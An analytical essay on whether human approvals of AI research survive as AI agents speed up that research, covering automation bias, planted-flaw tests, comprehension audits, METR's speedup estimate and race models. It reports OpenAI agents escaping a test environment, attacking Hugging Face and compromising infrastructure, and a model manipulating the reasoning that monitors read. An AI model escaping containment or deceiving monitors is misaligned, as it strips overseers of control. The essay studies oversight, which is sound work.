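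Participants mostly didn't notice. They usually remembered their choices correctly, but 52% felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. On 39% of the decisions, they had neither taken a position nor asked about alternatives.

Both options in this study were defensible, so an analyst with no strong view lost little by following the agent. The 86% measures how often the agent settled the question, and so held real authority. It is not an error rate, and it doesn't show how often people would accept a bad proposal.

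The study has other limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the agent was instructed to take sides. Participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started. An executive approving a training run would know her field better than the participants knew farming, but she would spend less time with the data.

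Agents favor certain options even without instructions. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If every team in a company uses the same model, several can reach the same answer without having checked each other's work. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays the researchers' warning that this false consensus could make safety reviews less independent.

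In the same report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median analysis took 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. Telling approvers to ignore the agents would probably make their decisions worse, so the practical question is how to keep the agents' help and still get an independent judgment.

### What makes people check automated advice

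When a question has a right answer, experiments can count the errors that bad advice causes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Even very experienced radiologists were correct only 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. For the least experienced, the figures were 20% and 80%. Experience therefore reduced the effect of bad advice, whereas in the Anthropic study neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, perhaps because expertise helps less when neither option is wrong.

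Delaying an AI's advice can help people judge it for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), gave 199 people AI advice on choosing ingredients for healthier meals. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced people's acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so a busy company may be less likely to adopt them voluntarily.

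Training has mixed results. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although some still followed a false diagnosis. General instruction in AI seems to protect people less. Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those given advice with planted errors scored about 73% on diagnostic cases, compared with 85% for those given sound advice. The course wasn't enough to stop bad advice from lowering scores, but the study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

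Lu, Wang and Yin, in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), found that people who always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation accepted less bad advice but also rejected more good advice. Whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI made no difference. When people could choose when to ask for a peer's view, they sometimes accepted less bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

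The approver can also bias an AI second opinion by how she asks for it. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that could run code and inspect the work they were grading. A tentative hint from a user who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about one in ten of their correct verdicts. The judges still gathered the right evidence but reinterpreted it to fit the hint, and often did so more when they investigated more. If an executive asks a second model whether it agrees that a run looks safe, the model may just repeat her view.

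Labelling advice as AI-generated is not a dependable safeguard either. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people were less willing to adopt an expression from a partner they believed was an AI, except in groups with a high proportion of agents. In those groups, people were most willing to adopt the agents' expressions and least satisfied with the resulting consensus. Agents already far outnumber people at frontier companies, but agreeing on expressions in an experiment is very different from approving a model.

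### Planting flawed proposals

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A company can test that control by planting flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones its approvers reject.

Airports test their screeners with software that inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage. A screener who flags one learns immediately that it was a test, and the airport records how many each screener catches. Clinical laboratories in the United States receive test samples whose contents the sender knows, typically five at a time, three times a year. The laboratories must treat these samples like patients' samples, but staff can usually tell that they are tests and may take extra care.

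An AI company could test its approvers by planting a dataset with contaminated test questions, a forecast that omits a major cost, or a safety report based on a test that never ran. It would have to make sure that nobody acted on an approved fake. It would also have to count how many sound proposals each approver rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted flaw.

The test measures whether approvers catch the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to plant. It probably overstates how well they would do if no flaws were planted. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images resembling X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Planting flaws makes flaws more common, so approvers stay more alert. That is a good reason to keep planting them, but it also means the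 score applies only while the company continues.

Planted changes add a modest delay to code review. A reviewer who gets one planted change each working day produces about 20 results a month. If she can handle 20 changes a day and already receives 18, the extra one raises the average wait from half a day to a day.

The method works much less well for the largest decisions. Suppose the chief scientist approves four large runs a year and spends three days on each. Testing her with twenty fake proposals would take sixty of her working days, and only one proposal in six would be real. If she rejected 16 of the 20 fakes, the 95% confidence interval for her true catch rate would still run from about 56% to 94%. A company could instead plant a single wrong figure in the documents for a real run and correct it before she signs. This takes minutes and would show whether she read the documents, but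 not whether she would recognise a bad plan.

Chan and colleagues propose a related exercise called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether the company's oversight catches the sabotage. *Comprehension Audits* points out that the proposal emphasises automated oversight more than the understanding of the people involved.

### Comprehension audits

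Comprehension audits, proposed in October 2026, test that understanding directly. Independent auditors question the people responsible for the work, and the work stops if they can't explain it. The auditors prepare without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts up to about ninety minutes and resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Someone on the team must be able to explain each important part of the design, the code and the process, and show reasonable familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can. One critical gap in understanding is enough to fail, and the team is judged on what people understood when they approved the work.

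If a quarter of all work would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. The suggested pilot has 22 audits over three months and would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from company staff, excluding the auditors' initial training. That is roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. A frontier company could easily afford this, but finding independent auditors who understand frontier research would probably be harder.

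Nobody has tried the audits yet, and *Comprehension Audits* acknowledges that a pilot with no failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect when they don't. The audits also test the team that did the work, so a company would have to extend them to an executive who only approves it.

A person can also understand a proposal without judging it independently. Most of the analysts in the Anthropic study could say what they had chosen and give a good argument for it, but the argument was often the agent's. They might well have passed an audit. The audit proposal tells auditors to disregard rehearsed or AI-generated answers, but these are hard to spot when the person sincerely believes them. A better question would be why a competent colleague might have chosen the other option, which the agents in the study rarely explained.

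Neither test is a substitute for the other, since an approver may understand a plan and miss its flaw, or reject a bad plan for a reason she can't explain. (Whether companies should have to publish the results is a separate question.)

### The price of an informed approval

An approval that takes seconds barely slows research, but it may add almost no safety. In the earlier example of a 180-day cycle, with agents a hundred times faster than people, a company that spends 3.6 days per cycle on approvals completes 68 cycles a year, compared with 207 if approvals are instant.

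Suppose, for illustration, that one cycle in a hundred produces a model with a serious hidden flaw, that an informed approver would catch 80% of these, and that someone who approves instantly would catch none. With instant approvals, about two flawed models get through a year. With informed approvals, about one gets through every seven years. Better decisions account for a factor of five in that difference. The remaining factor of three comes from making fewer models a year, which delays the flaws but doesn't prevent them.

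The reading needed for informed approvals would also take one chief scientist up to 245 days a year, which is more than a full-time job, on top of her other work. A company in this position has to share the approvals among several people, require them for fewer decisions, or let them become less informed. The last is the most likely because nobody has to decide on it.

Some improvements take little time. The approver can write down her view before opening the agents' recommendation. She can ask for the best case for each option, as Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest, though they haven't tested whether this works. She can ask to see the options the agents ranked lower. In *rTaste*, agents proposed five small experiments each, and their top choice matched the human auditors' favourite more often than chance. But the agents were worse at judging their proposals than at producing them, so a person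 who chooses among all five may add more than one who approves the agent's top choice.

### What a formal approval still does

Even an approver who rarely reads what she signs may be worth keeping. Her signature shows who is responsible, so investigators know whom to ask after an accident. Being responsible may also lead her to check more carefully before she signs. *Comprehension Audits* cites experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more and made fewer errors from trusting it.

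It can be unfair, however, to hold people responsible for something they don't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they couldn't understand or direct. A company may find that convenient. Other staff may also check less themselves if they assume that a signature means someone has looked. In that case, approval without review is worse than openly admitting that nobody reviewed the work.

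The better argument for formal approval is that it preserves a point at which work can stop. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who learns something important can overrule her subordinate at once, because she never gave up the right to decide. Suppose an engineer finds evidence of sabotage the day before a training run. If the run needs a signature, he knows whom to call, and the approver can stop it by not signing. If the run starts automatically, he has to find someone with the authority to interrupt it and persuade them to use it.

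This works only if the warning can reach her by a route the agents don't control, such as an engineer who still reads the logs or a monitor built on a different model. It also requires technical controls that prevent the run from starting until she signs. A company can easily test these controls by occasionally withholding a signature and seeing whether anything starts.

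## Speedups and slowdowns measured with people still in charge

People at Anthropic still made the go/no-go decisions in October 2026, but the evaluation group METR estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. This is the best public evidence on how fast research can go while approvals remain. In the same month Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup. OpenAI has published figures on what happened when it deliberately held back its own research.

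### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and partway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety.

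The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. METR included models that Anthropic never released and dated them by the day most employees could use them. Including these models matters because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

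| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. The METR team was not unanimous about the factor of two. The lower figure for all developers could mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than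 its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. All of these figures concern well-specified tasks, where a grader can check the answer, and not decisions such as which experiment deserves a month of computing.

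Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks, which would have been useful for the question of approvals. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

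In explaining the speedup to METR, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Neither remark, as Brinsa reports them, concerns approvals or review. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that approvals weren't yet a major limit on speed, but it's unclear how closely METR looked at them.

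In the earlier example of a 180-day research cycle with 3.6 days of approvals, doubling the pace shortens the cycle to 90 days. Removing the approvals would then increase the pace by about 4%, or by 25% if they took 18 days. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic could reasonably be 1.3 or 3, which is too coarse to detect either difference, and METR had no version of Anthropic without approvals for comparison.

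### Twelve times faster at a desk

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Still, if staff are anywhere near right, most of the gain is lost before it reaches the models. If the accelerated work were 12 times faster and the whole process twice as fast, Amdahl's law would imply that 45% of the original process hasn't become faster at all.

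It would be a mistake to put that 45% down to approvals. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, accounts for the whole gap without mentioning them. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
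2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery follows the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary factor may be about ten.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, and it may be close to the staff's own figure only by chance. But it shows that scarce compute and harder problems are enough to reduce a tenfold gain in labour to a doubling of progress. If approvals also slow progress, that doubling would require an even larger gain in labour.

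The people who give approvals are also unsure how much AI speeds up the work. Anthropic's public Risk Report in August described the speedup as significant but short of a doubling. But Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Crossing it brings extra duties, including outside review. An important part of Anthropic's oversight therefore depended on whether a number was above or below two, and nobody could measure that number to within a tenth.

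### Google DeepMind's 88%

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

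Seven weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI systems that help people design, train and debug the next models, and he gave no figure for the effect. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster. The October assessment came before three of the four releases, so the situation may have changed since.

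The Google and METR findings don't contradict each other outright either. METR got a factor of 1.1 under one set of assumptions, and a company that saw a change that small in its own index could fairly call it insignificant. One of the two companies may also have sped up while the other didn't. Both leave release decisions to people, so the existence of human approvals can't explain that difference. The length of the approvals might, but neither company publishes it.

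The 88% could reflect what AI can't do or what Google prefers to keep in human hands, because "steer" covers both. An engineer who corrects an agent's misunderstanding of a memory bug is making up for a missing skill, while one who tells the agent which feature to build is making a choice that would fall to someone however good the agent was. The figure also doesn't count approvals, so a person may have had to approve many of the other 12% before they merged.

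Evidence from elsewhere suggests that people still intervene in large part because the agents lack skill. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI found that over half of the tasks its agents completed successfully, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, had involved at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

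Whole research projects are harder for AI agents. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's technique lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of chip time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the paper's improvement. This is an early result based on one technique, but it fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training.

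Google has nevertheless said it will keep part of the human role by choice. Kavukcuoglu said that people would keep oversight of the self-improvement process, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the position as Google never fully dropping it. This promise has no end date, so it doesn't depend on how good the models are. The most likely reading is that most of the 88% will shrink as agents improve, and that a smaller part will stay for as long as Google keeps its promise.

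Google could measure how large each part is by letting agents finish a random sample of changes without steering, then having engineers grade them alongside steered changes without knowing which were which. If the steered changes were no better, the steering was a matter of habit or policy.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per person is much larger than any estimate of its research speedup. In 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out how large that gap should be. His analysis is a personal opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

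Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, in which a researcher's output depends on code *C* and on everything else *N*, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

$$Y = C^{a} N^{1-a}$$

The exponent *a* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be about half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with anything else, the researcher's speedup is the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The company's research speeds up less because it also depends on compute, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa uses a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed rises with labour to the power of 0.55. This gives a speedup of about 1.8 times for the company.

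So eight times the code would mean less than twice the progress even if every new line were as useful as the old ones, and many are probably less useful. In an earlier METR experiment, open-source developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks, with a central estimate of 1.83. Agents also make it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the argument for a large speedup fails. The table applies Kwa's formula and Greenblatt's rule to each case.

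| Assumption about the new code | Real increase in code | Speedup of a researcher | Speedup of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| The same functions take 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times as many lines, and half the code is nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to 8 times the old level two quarters later, and the newer models weren't three times as wordy as the ones before them. He estimates the researcher's speedup at about 2.5 times, though it could be higher because the calculation assumes AI gives no help outside coding.

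People's own reports show a similar gap between speed and value. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Kwa also models the effect of slow steps. If every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output, because even with instant coding they would only have twice as much time for the rest. The amount of code rose eightfold, so either the other work limits output less strictly than that or much of the code is of little use. Kwa favours the first explanation. A commenter on the analysis favoured the second, arguing that much of the new code goes into products and that the amount of merged code is easy for staff to raise.

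Neither explanation reveals much about approvals. Merged code has passed whatever review the company requires, so an eightfold rise means that eight times as much code passed that review. The code may then sit for a week until someone approves the training run that uses it, and that delay would not change the count of merged lines.

### What happened when OpenAI restricted its own research

OpenAI's figures from the summer of 2026 come closest to an experiment on deliberate delay. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that in July a swarm of the company's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service, which runs programs in isolation during training, and then restored it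 with many more restrictions.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. During the pause, staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended the monitoring. Some work resumed under stronger controls, and some remained paused. The public learned of the pause on 18 August, according to The Rundown AI.

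Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The restored container service was shared, so researchers couldn't avoid the new restrictions by switching to another model.

The rule of 7 August was narrower. After the preliminary evidence of critical hacking ability, OpenAI allowed staff to run Astra only in more secure environments. Over the following week, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the other models were already using about three times as much computing as Astra-class models.

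| Reinforcement learning workloads in OpenAI's analysis | Before the rule | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25 | 10 |
| Other models | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

The total therefore fell by only about 2%, even though Astra lost more than half of its share. Researchers also told OpenAI that they had found other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra.

The rule may not have caused all of Astra's decline. Between 20 July and 6 August, most Astra computing went to testing the new safety and security measures, and some of those tests may have finished. Astra's starting share was also unusual because the July restrictions had already reduced it. OpenAI's published figures cover one week at one company, with no comparison group.

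Even so, the shift makes sense, because a rule that covers one model leaves the chips free, and a company that pays for chips will use them. Such a rule therefore costs the company less than the 59% suggests, which makes it easier to impose when the evidence is still preliminary. It also works well if the danger lies in that model. If the worry is the pace of AI research as a whole, restricting one model does much less, because the work can move to other models, some of which might later need the same restriction. OpenAI itself concludes that discussions about pacing AI should cover what companies do with the computing that a restriction frees.

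### Why computing use is a poor measure of progress

The 2% fall in computing probably understates how much research OpenAI lost, because researchers who move to another model usually turn to work they had ranked lower, since otherwise they would already have been doing it. If an hour of computing was equally valuable on every model before the rule, and the redirected hours were worth half as much, the loss would be about 9% of the value of all the reinforcement learning in the analysis. If the redirected hours were worth nothing, it would be about 15%. The loss would be higher if researchers learn more from experiments on the company's best model than from experiments on older ones.

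Other counts of activity don't show the slowdown either. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, the same month that the Astra rule restricted the company's best model. More computing and better agents probably raised the number, and the experiments may have been smaller or less important.

It is also hard to tell from the release date whether the restrictions slowed OpenAI down. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about four weeks after the rule. Without the restrictions, Astra might have come out in August. But staff may have needed those weeks anyway to finish safety tests and prepare the service for customers, in which case the restrictions would not have delayed the release.

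OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more delays of this kind. Kahn quotes him as predicting that progress will "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". One reason is that Astra can manipulate the written reasoning that monitors read, and models can now complete some complex tasks without writing any reasoning. Pachocki also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. If his prediction is right, distrust of models will limit research more as they improve, unlike a lack of skill, which limits it less.

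### The measurement nobody publishes

None of these figures shows how long finished work waits for a person's approval. OpenAI's November 2026 follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, measures agent use, researchers' time, research activity, code, experiments and capability scores separately, but has no heading for time spent waiting for approval. Anthropic's figure for how long agent sessions wait for people doesn't separate approvals from other causes.

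A company could collect the missing data with a few timestamps, most of which its software already records. It would need to separate the types of approval, because an hour's delay to a code change and a week's delay to a release have different causes and remedies.

| Approval | Waiting starts when | Work that can continue meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Merging a code change | The change has passed its automated tests | Changes that don't depend on it |
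| Launching a large training run | The plan and code are ready and the chips are free | Smaller experiments |
| Accepting a safety finding | The tests and the written analysis are complete | Further tests, preparation for release |
| Lifting a security restriction | The team has met the stated conditions | Research on other models |
| Releasing a model | The model and its safety documents are ready | Work on the next model |

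In each case, the wait ends when the approver decides. Recording when she first opened the proposal would separate its time in the queue from the time she spent considering it.

The company would also have to record which waits were on the critical path. Dividing the total of those waits by the length of the cycle gives the share of the cycle that was delay caused by approvals.

Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence applies only weakly to numbers like these. Knowing the median number of days a finished model waits for a release decision would not help anyone train a better one, though a detailed account of bottlenecks might well help a competitor.

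## Why a company might drop an approval, and why it might keep it

A company that knew exactly how long its approvals took would still have to decide whether they were worth the wait. If its rivals stopped waiting for approval, it might feel that it had to stop too. But an approval can also save money and reassure customers, so a company that waits longer doesn't necessarily lose to its rivals.

### How competition could push people out

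Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to eventually hand over all of their AI research to AI agents, including the go/no-go decisions. They argue from Amdahl's law that the more of the research agents do, the more each remaining human step holds it up. Competition makes that delay more damaging, especially if an early lead could become permanent. They quote an Anthropic essay in which an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this may expect a week's delay to cost far more than a week's revenue.

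However, the essay is about global AI leadership, and a country could keep a lasting lead without any one of its companies doing so. Pistillo and colleagues describe early signs that the choice of experiments is being handed to AI systems, but they give no example of a company that has let an AI system approve a large training run or a release.

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, argues against trying to keep AI safe by limiting it to advice that people approve and carry out. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-speed trading system, faster software can at most double the system's speed, which leaves the firm at a crippling disadvantage to one that has removed the person. The gain from removing the person grows as the software gets faster, so a firm may accept an AI that makes somewhat worse decisions than the person would.

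Branwen adds that the person's contribution shrinks. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a chess program. At first they chose most of the moves themselves, and later they mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click.

Branwen concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together could slow or even stop the change, but thinks the pressure to make it will always be there. That is probably true, but companies don't always give in to constant pressure. Most keep buying insurance, for example, despite constant pressure to spend less on it.

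Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and states serve people largely because they depend on human work, and that this dependence will fade as AI takes over that work. In their view, companies that keep strict human oversight would be at a serious disadvantage, and competitors would eventually replace those that resisted the shift.

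Their paper also describes how firms stop investing in human skills that they expect to automate, which could weaken an approval before anyone drops it. A company that expects an AI system to approve its training runs in 2028 has little reason to train a new approver in 2026. Its approvals then get worse, which makes them easier to drop. Laws may not protect approvals either, because companies can use the profits from automation to influence the governments that would have to require them.

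The argument's weak point for frontier companies is its claim that slower firms disappear. That claim works best in a market with many firms and thin margins. Frontier AI has only a few companies, and they are rich. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised 141 billion dollars and still has 131 billion, so it could be slower than its rivals for years without going bankrupt. The pressure to drop an approval would have to come mainly from executives' fear of falling behind, and executives can disagree about how much to fear that.

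*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose influence. Whether progress will be uninterrupted is part of the dispute over approvals, because an approval gives somebody the chance to interrupt it.

The arguments therefore depend on different premises, and a reader can accept one without the others.

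| Argument | What pushes the person out | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* | Users prefer systems that act without waiting | The AI decides well enough, and neither law nor fear of disaster outweighs the gain in speed |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms with strict oversight lose their markets | Slower firms really do lose their place, and governments don't protect them |
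| Pistillo and colleagues | The last human steps become more and more costly | Approvals lie on the critical path, and being ahead is worth a great deal |

### A model of a race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the tradeoff between speed and safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

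A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But with *n* teams, it had a one-in-*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

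$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions. The paper also shows what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know every team's. The table applies the paper's formulas to four races.

| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Risk of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
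| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

For approvals, the most interesting number is *μ*, which measures how much real differences between teams matter compared with what a team can gain by cutting precautions. When approvals took up 2% of a research cycle, skipping them could hardly change who finished first, so *μ* was high. Faster agents make skipping worth more, which lowers *μ*. If two teams know nothing and have an enmity of 1, both take full precautions until *μ* falls below 2, then start cutting them.

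Surprisingly, teams in the model that know nothing are always at least as safe as teams that know something. This could count against proposals that companies publish how fast their research is going, since each would learn how close the race was. But the model leaves out regulators, customers and staff, who could use the same figures to hold a company to its promises.

The model also assumes that the race has a single finish line, that nothing after it matters, and that the only downside of cutting precautions is the risk of disaster. Real companies release a new AI model every few months, and a company that is second in March can be first in June. The race model is best at showing how the danger changes with the number of rivals or their hostility, and its percentages are not forecasts.

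### Two companies and one approval

A smaller example shows how two companies could both drop an approval that both would prefer to keep. Suppose each expects to earn 50 if both keep it. A company that drops it alone becomes faster and takes 10 from its rival. Each company that drops it also risks an accident, at an expected cost of 6 to each company, because a serious accident would turn customers and regulators against both.

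| | Rival keeps the approval | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps it** | 50 for the company, 50 for the rival | 34 for the company, 54 for the rival |
| **Company drops it** | 54 for the company, 34 for the rival | 38 for the company, 38 for the rival |

The company does better by dropping the approval whether its rival keeps it (54 points rather than 50) or drops it (38 rather than 34). The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and each ends up with 38 instead of the 50 each would get if both kept it. The 10 points cancel out, leaving only the two accident risks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger.

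Suppose a company that drops the approval also expects to lose 5 through fines, departing staff or cancelled contracts, for example because it has a 10% chance of losing 50. Dropping the approval now brings 49 rather than 50 if the rival keeps its own, and 33 rather than 34 if the rival has already dropped it, so keeping it is the better choice either way. A modest penalty is enough because it only has to exceed the difference between what the company gains from the rival and what it expects to lose from its own accident risk.

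It may stop being enough. The speed gained by dropping an approval grows in proportion to the speed of the rest of the research, as in the earlier example of a 180-day cycle. Suppose the points a company takes from its rival grow in the same proportion, reaching 10 when agents do the rest of the work ten times faster than people.

| Speed of all other work | Points taken from the rival | Net gain from dropping the approval | Net gain with a penalty of 5 |
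|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 | −5 | −10 |
| 5x | 5 | −1 | −6 |
| 10x | 10 | +4 | −1 |
| 20x | 20 | +14 | +9 |

At the original speed, a company's own accident risk is enough to deter it from dropping the approval. Above six times that speed, the company needs another reason to keep it, and above eleven times, a penalty of 5 is no longer enough. So the fact that a company kept its approvals throughout 2025 doesn't show that it will keep them in 2028, even if its executives still care just as much about safety.

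The company may also be slow to notice the change. Zinner found that Anthropic admitted in its November filing that it had, in the past, noticed a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. Executives debating an approval might therefore judge it by how much delay it used to cause.

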